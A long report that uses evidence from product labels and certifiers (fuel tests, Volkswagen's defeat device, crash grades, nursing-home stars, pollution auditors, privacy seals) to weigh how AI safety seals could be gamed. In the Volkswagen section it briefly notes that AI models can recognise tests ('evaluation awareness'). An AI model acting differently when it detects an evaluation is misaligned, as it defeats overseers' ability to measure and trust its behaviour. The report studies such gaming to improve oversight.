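Because the legal maximum depends on a refrigerator's size and features, the seal shows that a model is efficient for its type, not that it uses little electricity. Suppose the law allows 700 kilowatt-hours a year for a large model with an ice maker and 500 for a small one without. The large model earns the seal at 560 but still uses more than a small model without the seal. An AI seal with separate requirements for, say, companionship chatbots and homework helpers would have the same weakness, because a certified companionship chatbot could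 be riskier for a teenager than an uncertified homework helper.

### Who gains from the seal

Refrigerator buyers were willing to pay $16 to $75 for the Energy Star label, or 1.2% to 5.7% of the average price. Houde estimates that the label raised the price of certified refrigerators by about as much, 1% to 6%, and found similar premiums for dishwashers, clothes washers and air conditioners.

A simple comparison of prices would not have shown this. At the large retailer whose sales Houde studied, certified refrigerators cost $186 more on average than uncertified ones in 2008 and $104 less in 2010, because the two groups differed in much besides the seal. Rule changes allow a better comparison. When the requirement rose in 2008, about half of the models on the market lost their certification, so researchers could see what happened when refrigerators lost the seal but were otherwise unchanged.

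Sellers thus captured much of what the label was worth to buyers, which gives firms a financial reason to join. It also affects who pays for certification. Houde modelled a licensing fee on certified products, which the first Trump administration had proposed as a replacement for public funding. Manufacturers would pass almost all of the fee on to their customers. It could easily cover the programme's costs and would do little environmental harm, but every fee level considered would leave society slightly worse off because fewer people would buy efficient appliances. Public funding is the better option in this model, if a government is willing to provide it.

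Rebates also make it hard to judge the label's appeal from sales of certified refrigerators. Electricity companies and states gave these rebates to buyers, and the average was $104 in 2010, more than the highest estimate of what the label itself was worth.

### When a seal replaces better information

The EnergyGuide label already shows a product's energy use and running cost. Energy Star only gives a simpler summary of this information, so its effect depends on what buyers would have done without it. *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018) used the retailer's sales from 2008 to 2011 to study this effect.

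The approach relies on a difference between running cost, which varies continuously across models and with local electricity prices, and the seal, which a model either has or lacks. If buyers respond to running cost, a model that costs slightly less to run should sell slightly better, and the effect should be larger where electricity is expensive. If they respond to the seal, sales should jump at the certification threshold and change little with anything else.

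Houde found that some refrigerator buyers relied on the seal, some considered running costs, and a large group seemed to ignore energy altogether. People with high incomes were more likely to consider running costs, and people with low incomes were more likely to ignore energy. Buyers who relied on the seal valued it at far more than the electricity they would save. They may have enjoyed doing something for the environment, or assumed that a certified refrigerator was better in other ways.

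The seal helps people who would otherwise have ignored energy use, but it harms those who would have read the EnergyGuide label and rely on the seal instead. In Houde's simulation, the two effects nearly cancel out, and consumers would be a few dollars better off without the seal. The simulation holds firms' behaviour fixed, so it leaves out any improvements manufacturers made to earn the seal.

AI seals carry the same risk. A company choosing a model for ten thousand employees might now have somebody read the system card, but could skip that step if the model had a seal. A parent would not read a 212-page system card anyway, so even a crude seal would probably be an improvement, provided it was accurate.

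Energy Star is well known and more than 30 years old, but it still depends on a budget that politicians can cut. The Alliance to Save Energy's *ENERGY STAR at the Crossroads* reports that the administration tried to end the programme's federal funding, but Congress provided $33 million for the 2026 financial year. The head of the EPA, Lee Zeldin, had also talked of moving or privatising the programme (Bloomberg Law, *EPA's Popular Energy Star Program Moved to Energy Department*, 2026). On 3 March 2026, the EPA and the Department of Energy agreed to move it to the Department of Energy. They published a transition plan on 28 August (EPA, *ENERGY STAR*, 2026), and the trade association ASA expects the transfer to be complete by July 2027 (*ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE*, 2026).

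### Security labels for connected devices

Security labels for internet-connected devices are the closest digital equivalent of an AI safety label, since the software in these devices, like a chatbot, changes after the sale. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched a label with four levels in 2020. The lowest level covers basics such as not shipping every device with the same default password, and the two highest require tests by an outside laboratory. Finland and Germany later agreed to recognise the label alongside their own.

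The scheme is voluntary for most devices, but Singapore requires Wi-Fi routers to meet the lowest level. This exception is sensible because the choice experiment by Johnson and colleagues suggests that the maker of a basic router would gain little by voluntarily labelling it with a low grade.

The United States chose a seal, the Cyber Trust Mark, which the Federal Communications Commission approved in March 2024. A code beside the mark was meant to link buyers to details such as how long the manufacturer would supply security updates. The commission picked the testing company UL Solutions to lead the programme, then opened an inquiry in 2025 into the company's ties to China. UL Solutions gave up the role in December 2025. By then the mark had not appeared on products, so manufacturers and buyers had not been able to respond to it.

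## Comparing labels with reality: how scores are gamed

An efficient refrigerator and one that the manufacturer has merely tuned for the laboratory can carry the same seal. To tell them apart, researchers measure the labelled product again in ordinary use and compare the result with the label. When the label gives a number, the comparison is

gap = (result in use − result on the label) / result on the label.

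A car rated at 5 litres per 100 km that burns 6 has a gap of 20%.

A gap between a product's label and its real-world performance doesn't prove gaming by itself. People who drive fast with the air conditioning on will burn more fuel than a test under milder conditions predicts, even if the carmaker ran the test honestly. The evidence is stronger if the gap grows once the rating matters more to firms, or if it appears in some products but not in similar ones. Evidence of what firms changed is stronger still.

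### Cigarette filters and the smoking machine

For decades, American cigarette advertisements gave tar and nicotine figures from a smoking machine. Under the Federal Trade Commission's method, the machine took a two-second, 35 ml puff every minute. Machine-measured tar fell from nearly 40 mg per cigarette in the mid-1950s to about 12 mg in the late 1990s.

Manufacturers lowered the machine readings partly by putting tiny holes in the filter. As CancerNetwork explains, the machine drew in a lot of air through the holes and little smoke, while smokers who drew hard got much more smoke. Smokers could also cover the holes with their lips or fingers. Suppose the holes make each puff half air, so that a cigarette that would otherwise measure 12 mg of tar measures 6 mg. A smoker who covers the holes still gets 12 mg, as does one who leaves them open and draws in twice as much.

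The US National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001) reviewed how machine readings for cigarettes related to disease. A conference abstract from the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, *Does smoking of ultra-low 'tar' cigarettes result in reduced intake* (2002), quotes its main conclusion that smokers adjust their intake to get enough nicotine to satisfy their addiction, and achieve "complete compensation for nicotine delivery" by smoking weaker cigarettes more intensively. The labelled differences in nicotine between brands therefore largely disappeared when people smoked the cigarettes.

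Smokers worried about their health were the most likely to act on the tar and nicotine figures, and some switched to a "light" brand when they might otherwise have quit. The figures therefore did more harm than a label that buyers ignored would have done. The US Federal Trade Commission withdrew its support for the test method behind the figures in 2008, and a 2009 law banned words such as "light" and "mild" from cigarette packets and advertising.

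Chatbot users also adjust, since someone who gets a refusal can reword the question and try again. A test that uses each question only once records just the refusal.

### Fuel consumption on the road

New cars in Europe must carry a label showing fuel consumption. Until 2017 the figure came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle, in which a professional driver drove the car on rollers through a set series of speeds. A separate test measured how easily the car coasted. Outside laboratories ran the tests, but carmakers paid them.

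The test rules gave carmakers considerable latitude in preparing cars. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) cites media and industry accounts of carmakers removing side mirrors and optional equipment, taping over seams and over-inflating tyres for the test. Carmakers could also tune the engine to the test's exact speeds and accelerations.

Reynaert and Sallee measured the gap between official and on-road fuel consumption using records from a Dutch company that issues cards for buying fuel. Drivers enter the car's mileage at each purchase. Removing unreliable entries left 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers. The average gap was about 12% for cars released in 1998 and almost 55% for those released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014. On-road consumption fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to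 5.9 in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the official improvement since regulation began was false.

The timing suggests gaming. The rating had appeared on consumer labels for roughly a decade before 2007, and the gap was fairly stable for most of that time. Then the EU announced limits on each carmaker's average emissions, which it calculates from the same test, and several countries tied car taxes to the rating. The average firm would have faced a fine of €1,250 per vehicle if it had not changed its range of cars. The gap then widened for every large carmaker.

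The policy affected all carmakers at once, so there is no control group. But Reynaert and Sallee accounted for changes in the mix of models, the season, the distance driven and, in one version, the age of the car, and the gap still grew by 34 to 46 percentage points. Most of the drivers had company cars and employers who paid for the fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people, but that would affect the size of the gap more than its growth.

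Car buyers may have gained from this gaming. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, it spared carmakers the cost of meeting the limits honestly, and the resulting fall in prices was worth more to buyers than what they lost from the bad information. This comparison leaves out the damage from the extra carbon dioxide. The gain also depends on having a limit to evade. Without one, gaming only makes a product look better than it is, so firms can charge more and buyers lose. The same would apply to an AI label with no legal limit behind it, such as Singapore's card.

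### A better laboratory test, and a new gap

From September 2017, the EU replaced the old laboratory test with a more realistic laboratory test. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) tracks the gap between official and real-world CO2 values among German drivers who log their fuel on a website. The gap grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016. It was 11% to 12% for cars registered from 2021 to 2023, which carmakers had to put through the new test.

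The improvement is real, but the gap has started to grow again. New cars now record their lifetime fuel use, and data from about 8 million of them show a gap of 18% for combustion cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. This is a small change over a short period, but the longer trend is more worrying. Between 2018 and 2023, official emissions from new cars with an engine fell by 16%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by 1%. Dutch fuel-card data also show the gap for petrol and diesel cars growing from 2022 (Government of the Netherlands, *Real world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars*, 2025).

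Plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery and an engine, do far worse. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value, mainly because the test assumes people drive on electricity more often than they do. Carmakers benefit from this assumption without having to tamper with anything. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that for 2024 the averages were 145 g of carbon dioxide per kilometre on the road and 24 g in the test. The EU plans to correct the assumption further in 2027. Firms may fight to keep a flaw in a test even if they didn't design it. The carmakers' association wants to cancel the 2027 correction, according to Transport & Environment, which campaigns for cleaner transport.

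### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen went further than tape and tyre pressure, using software that detected when a diesel car was being tested and turned the emission controls fully on only then. According to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The emissions rule works like a compulsory seal, since a car that fails can't go on sale. Like Volkswagen's software, AI models can sometimes recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

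Engineers at West Virginia University made the discovery by putting portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and driving them around California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) compared the cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, with the legal limit of about 0.043 g per kilometre.

| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
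| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, about a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit in hilly country |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the first two cars were Volkswagens. Three cars are a tiny sample, but gaps this large can be detected without a bigger one. The third car showed that a diesel could meet the limit in much ordinary driving, which made it harder to blame the other two cars' emissions on road conditions.

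The measurements didn't show how the cars were doing it. In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of using the software. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars in the United States were affected, and some emitted up to 40 times the limit. The first were 2009 models, so the deception had lasted about six years. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. A week after the accusation, the EPA announced that it would add checks for such software to its testing.

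The line between deception and permitted tuning is still in dispute. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an English judge rejected most of the main allegations in a ruling on 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and the Peugeot and Citroën brands. The ruling counts a device as a "defeat device" only if its purpose is to make the emission controls work differently when it senses the test. The claimants' lawyers said this definition was much narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe and were considering an appeal. Under this judge's reading, a car can pollute far more on the road than in the laboratory without breaking the law. A regulator that relied on proving intent would therefore miss much of the gap between laboratory and road emissions that matters to the public.

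### The untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, buys cars, crashes them and grades the results. In 2012 it added a test in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 mph. Such crashes miss most cars' main front structure. By 2016, thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top grade, "good".

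IIHS then crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had a "good" grade for the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) rates one good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor on the passenger side. The poor one was the Toyota RAV4. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into its cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open.

A visual inspection would have missed some of the asymmetry. With their bumper covers off, the Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides, but the passenger's side gave way more. IIHS suspects that the manufacturers used a stronger material or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side only.

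Unlike taping over a car's seams, this did improve the driver's protection. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more cars quickly. The problem is closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's worry about unmeasured work. A parent who saw "good" and put a teenager in the passenger seat could easily have thought the grade covered both seats.

An older test helps explain why the passenger side was neglected. In a crash involving 40% of the car's width, the two SUVs that IIHS checked, including the RAV4, protected the passenger about as well as the driver. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side, so a manufacturer that sells the same car worldwide has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the narrower test, so manufacturers didn't have the same reason to strengthen both sides for it. Several testers with somewhat different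 tests can thus prevent gaming that a single tester can't, even if none of them is trying to detect it.

IIHS introduced a passenger-side small overlap crash test in 2017. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned a "good" rating in a later round. The groups of cars were different, so this isn't an exact before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that manufacturers could improve passenger-side protection once a grade depended on it.

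### Nursing-home stars

The US agency that runs Medicare has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since December 2008. The overall rating starts with state inspection results and can then rise or fall with separate ratings for staffing and for quality measures, such as how many residents have pressure sores. For years the homes themselves supplied the staffing figures and the data behind the quality measures.

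The self-reported stars rose much faster than those based on inspections. By early 2015, about 80% of homes had four or five stars for quality measures. When the agency made the cutoffs stricter that February, the share fell to about half.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agency grades inspections on a curve within each state. Only about the top tenth of homes in a state can get five stars for inspections, so the average inspection rating could not have risen even if every home had improved. The quality measures had fixed cutoffs, so those ratings could rise either because care improved or because homes reported more flattering data.

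*Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) used Medicare hospital bills, which nursing homes don't write, to find residents with serious injuries from a fall, then checked whether the homes had reported those falls. The homes had reported only 57.5% of about 150,000 such falls. Carelessness may explain some of the omissions, but a home that fails to report falls looks safer whatever the reason.

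Staffing figures were also too high. Homes used to report their staffing for the two weeks before an inspection, so a home that could guess the inspection date could bring in extra staff. In 2018 the agency switched to payroll records. Kaiser Health News found that reported staffing was lower under the new method at seven in ten homes, by 12% on average. Payroll data are harder to inflate because they cover every day and auditors can check them against what the home paid.

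### Privacy labels in app stores

Since December 2020, developers who submit a new app or an update to Apple's App Store have had to declare what data the app collects. Apple turns the answers into a label but doesn't routinely verify them, so a developer can give a wrong answer without having to game a test.

Researchers can check an app's privacy label by running the app and recording where it sends data. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) did this for 1,759 iPhone apps. Of those labelled as collecting no data, 80% contained at least one tracking component and 69% contacted a known tracking company as soon as they started. Some of these labels may still have been accurate, because Apple's definition of collecting data has exceptions. Developers also build apps with other companies' code and may not know what data it sends. Similarly, a firm that builds a chatbot on another company's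 model could fill in the chatbot card wrongly because it doesn't know enough about the model.

Google introduced similar labels in 2022. In *See No Evil* (2023), Mozilla compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. Developers write both documents, so the discrepancies show that developers contradict themselves, but not which document is right.

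The labels may still have affected downloads. Bian, Ma and Tang, in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, compared iPhone apps with their Android versions, which had no such labels at the time. They estimate that downloads fell by about 14% on iPhones, and by more for apps that collected more data. Apple was changing other privacy rules in the same period, so the labels may not have caused the whole drop. If the estimate is roughly right, the labels hurt honest developers, because an app that admits to tracking its users loses customers to a rival that tracks them just as much and denies it.

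Apple's response has been modest. Since 2024 it has required the makers of many widely used code components to list the data they collect. This helps developers who want to fill in the privacy label correctly but does little about those who don't.

### What predicts gaming

A label seems likely to encourage gaming if it uses a fixed test that firms know in advance, relies on figures that firms supply themselves, has a sharp cutoff, or covers a harm that buyers can't see. The cases provide stronger evidence for some of these features than for others.

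| Label or rule | Fixed, published test | Who produced the figures | Sharp cutoff | Could buyers see the gap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tar and nicotine | Yes | Laboratories with smoking machines | No | No |
| Fuel consumption | Yes | Laboratories that carmakers paid | Only for a carmaker's average | Yes, from their fuel bills |
| Diesel emissions | Yes | Mostly carmakers | Yes | No |
| Crash grades | Yes | IIHS | Yes | Not before a crash |
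| Nursing-home stars | For staffing, a short reporting period | Mostly the homes | Yes | Partly |
| App privacy | No test | Developers | No | No |

A predictable test is the best supported of the four factors, because every label that relied on a test had a predictable one. Self-reporting makes gaming easier, but outside testing doesn't prevent it. Tar ratings were gamed even though the smoking machine worked as intended, and crash ratings were gamed even though IIHS ran its own crashes. Gaming doesn't require a cutoff either. Tar and fuel ratings had none for individual products, and in the earlier padding example, a finer scale ended the bunching but not the padding. Visible harm didn't prevent gaming, since drivers paid for the extra fuel every week, though few would have known whether to blame the rating or their own driving.

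These are notorious failures, so they can't show how often labels with such features get gamed. Chile's sugar warning had a fixed, public and sharp limit, and the harm was hard to see, yet cereal makers removed sugar. The laboratory measures the same sugar that the shopper eats, whereas smokers don't inhale through a filter the way a smoking machine does. How closely the test matches ordinary use may therefore matter more than any of the four features, because it determines whether cheating is cheaper than improving the product.

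People also have more reason to game a score when the rewards are larger. The gap between labelled and actual fuel use grew little for years, then grew quickly once fines and taxes depended on the same number. A small voluntary AI label might look trustworthy in its first years only because nobody has much to gain from gaming it. If a government later used the same score to decide which models could go on sale, that early record would be a poor guide to whether the score could still be trusted.

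In most of these cases, the evidence came from data collected for purposes other than labelling, such as fuel purchases, hospital bills, payrolls and network traffic. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is its ordinary conversations, which the developer holds.

### When designing to the test makes products safer

Firms that design for a test can still make better products, as diesel cars now show. Since September 2017, new models in Europe have had to meet limits for nitrogen oxides on the road as well as in the laboratory. For *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre measured emissions from 117 cars on the road with portable equipment. Most of the diesels from before the change emitted far more than the laboratory limit of 0.08 or 0.18 grams per kilometre, and some emitted several grams. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules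 met their limit on the road.

The road limit was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit, later 1.43 times and, for the newest standard, 1.1 times. The scientists also stayed within the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that the rules cover, so a car could still do badly outside them. But roadside sensors, which measure any passing car, support the result. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) draws on such measurements across Europe from 2013 to 2023. It finds that every manufacturer had made cars with excessive emissions, and that diesel emissions have since fallen close to the low levels of petrol cars.

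Carmakers were still designing for the test. But a car can't easily detect a test on a real road with changing traffic, so the easiest way to pass is to keep the emission controls working. The same firms still get their fuel ratings from laboratory tests, and over the same years the gap between those ratings and actual fuel use has been growing again.

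## Studies of certifiers: who pays them, who checks them, and how they grow lenient

Carmakers and cigarette makers got misleading scores from tests that laboratories mostly ran as intended. A label can also mislead because the certifier is lenient. An inspector may pass a product that misses the standard. A certifier may lower its written standard but keep the same mark. Or each certifier may stay as strict as before while firms move to the most lenient one. All three raise the pass rate, so the rate alone can't show which is happening, and the remedies differ. Retesting products exposes a lenient inspector but not a low standard, because the products do meet that standard.

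### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The written rules are strict. Audit teams must recertify every two years, a firm can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors can lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor. Plants paid about $480 per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably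 reporting readings they had never taken.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

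Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the usual system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for dust in chimney gas, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. The auditors reported 73% of their dust readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. The back-checks show that auditors were making up numbers. They rule out the other possible explanation for the bunching below the limit, that plants were cleaning up just enough to comply.

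The results for all pollutants together show how much the reforms changed.

| System | Readings within the limit, back-checks | Readings within the limit, auditors' reports | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed system | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 points |

The reforms cut false passes by about 80%. False passes are counted per pollutant reading, not per plant, and each plant had several readings. Because pollution varies from day to day, an honest auditor's reading could differ from a back-check, but it should be too high about as often as too low.

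In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked both with and without the reforms, and these firms reported more violations where the reforms applied. Leniency therefore didn't come only from a few dishonest firms, and a scheme can't avoid it simply by choosing certifiers with good reputations.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution did not clearly change. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

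The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the improvement, probably because accurate reports gave plants a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than 50%, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

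The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still skip the readings if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. When the accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reformed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But the pay began at all of the reformed plants at once, at the start of a new audit year, so something else that changed then could have caused the jump.

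The researchers roughly estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and bring $7,300 in benefits, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if back-checkers began colluding with auditors. According to 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. That list does not include accuracy pay, the reform with the best evidence for its individual effect.

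### When a client can go elsewhere

Many American drivers must have their car's exhaust tested, and most states that require this leave the testing to private firms. Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. This fits the theory that certifiers are lenient to avoid losing clients' fees, since a garage with no competitors nearby keeps its customers even if it fails their cars.

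The study is observational, and areas with many garages may differ from other areas in ways that affect pass rates. It also has no back-checks like Gujarat's to show which cars should have failed. But garages lose customers whose cars they fail, which is direct evidence of the pressure on them, and that pressure is stronger where drivers have more choice.

Bennett and colleagues argue that leniency is a particular danger where rules restrict price competition. A garage that can't attract drivers with a lower price can still offer them an easier test. Gujarat's reforms also fixed the price, but they stopped plants from choosing their auditors. A government that copied only the fixed fee could make leniency worse.

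Credit rating agencies face similar pressure, because the companies and governments that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. Moody's and S&P had long dominated the market when a third agency, Fitch, began to grow. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. The drop in accuracy suggests that the ratings did not rise simply because borrowers had become safer.

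*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) disputes this result. It found no relation between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings after adjusting for unobserved differences between industries. The adjustment matters because Fitch may have grown most in industries where ratings would have risen anyway.

The evidence on whether competition pushes ratings up is also mixed for government bonds. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another rival, DBRS, gained share.

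The case against payment by issuers is somewhat stronger. Duflo and colleagues cite a study comparing an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. They also cite a study of one agency's ratings of complex debt securities. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Part of the agency evidently had better information than its published ratings reflected.

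### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

In the 2000s, thousands of websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certifier that charged them for it. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* compared more than 500,000 popular sites with and without the seal, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that checks websites automatically. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

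An untrustworthy site was therefore about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal. Edelman attributed this to adverse selection, meaning that the worst sites had the most reason to apply. A well-known shop gains little from a seal, while a dubious site may gain a lot and will get through if the check is easy. Edelman (2006) also pointed out that certifiers may be paid for each certificate they issue and get nothing for rejecting an applicant.

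The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. This comparison matters because large commercial sites might be more likely both to buy a seal and to be flagged by SiteAdvisor. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. A certifier can reject that many applicants and still certify a group that is worse than average, so this doesn't refute the finding. A better defence is that TRUSTe certified how sites handled personal data, while SiteAdvisor also looked at other kinds of harm, so some sites may have met TRUSTe's standard and still deserved a bad rating. The study therefore can't show whether TRUSTe checked sites too leniently or its standard covered too little.

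A rival seal, BBBOnline, required more work from the certifier and seemed to be a better sign of a legitimate site. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* reports that BBBOnline's seal was on only 600 to 700 sites, while TRUSTe's was on more than 2,400. As in Fischer and Lyon's model of competing labels, the stricter label survived, but most firms that wanted a label chose the easier one.

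### Fake products and Energy Star

Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress, posed as manufacturers for *Energy Star Program* (2010). Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack* (2010) reports that they set up four fake companies between June 2009 and March 2010 and submitted 20 products that didn't exist. Energy Star approved 15, including a gas-powered alarm clock, rejected two and never answered about the other three.

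The team submitted the alarm clock late in the investigation. One investigator told Graham, in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher*, that they began with ordinary products, and when these got through without any real scrutiny, they tried odder ones to see whether anybody was checking. The Day's *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products* reports that real companies asked to buy two of the fake products because the invented firms were on Energy Star's list of partners.

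An EPA official responded that the fakes posed no problem for consumers because nobody could buy them. But the same process would presumably have approved a real product with the same false claims. The EPA also said it tested products already on sale, which is a better defence because such tests work like back-checks. But according to Green Building Advisor's *The Energy Star Audit Wobble*, the agency's inspector general had called for more product testing a few months earlier.

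The twenty fake applications show that a dishonest firm could easily get the seal, but they don't show how many firms did. Because public agencies ran the programme, they also show that a certifier can be lenient even when it doesn't depend on its clients for money. The independent testing introduced afterwards should stop fake products like the alarm clock. But if manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory, it will have much the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat's usual system.

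### The breast implants that a certifier passed

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that it had secretly filled with an unapproved silicone gel. European rules required a certifier to approve the company's quality system and the implant's design. TÜV Rheinland, one of several German testing companies that use the TÜV name, first approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. PIP began using the unapproved gel in October 2002, and the French health products regulator discovered it during an inspection in March 2010.

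A ruling by France's highest court, the Cour de cassation (2023), describes what the auditors missed. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. It deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but didn't add fake purchases of the approved gel. Auditors visited in November 2004 and later said they had checked the purchasing department, so they could have found the discrepancy. Employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, much as driving Volkswagen's cars on ordinary roads exposed their emissions.

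In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the final products, and that PIP systematically concealed the evidence. French criminal courts found that TÜV Rheinland was itself a victim of PIP's fraud. This doesn't clear the company of negligence, because an auditor that was deceived may also have been careless.

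The civil courts took years to settle what the certifier should have done:

- **2013 to 2018.** A French court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeals court cleared it in 2015, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports. The Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 decision in 2018.
- **2017.** The EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers have no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They must take all necessary steps if there are signs that a device may not meet the rules.
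- **2021.** In a separate group of claims, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) announced that the court had held the certifier liable. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 for lack of proof that the women had the certified model.
- **2023.** The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of negligence but quashed the award of damages. The appeals court had made the certifier pay for harm from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. A court in Lyon had to reconsider the damages.

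According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, two further rulings in 2024 held that the certifier could be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections but did not.

Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that a court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each in February 2023. At that rate, compensation for 13,456 women would total about €223 million. But the ruling that confirmed the negligence came more than 18 years after the audit of November 2004. A manager worried about losing a client this year may not give much weight to a judgment that far away.

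PIP paid for its certification, but the rulings don't show that this made the auditors careless. One case also can't show how often certifiers miss such signs.

### Which kind of leniency the studies support

These cases are often cited together as proof that certifiers grow lenient, but they support different claims.

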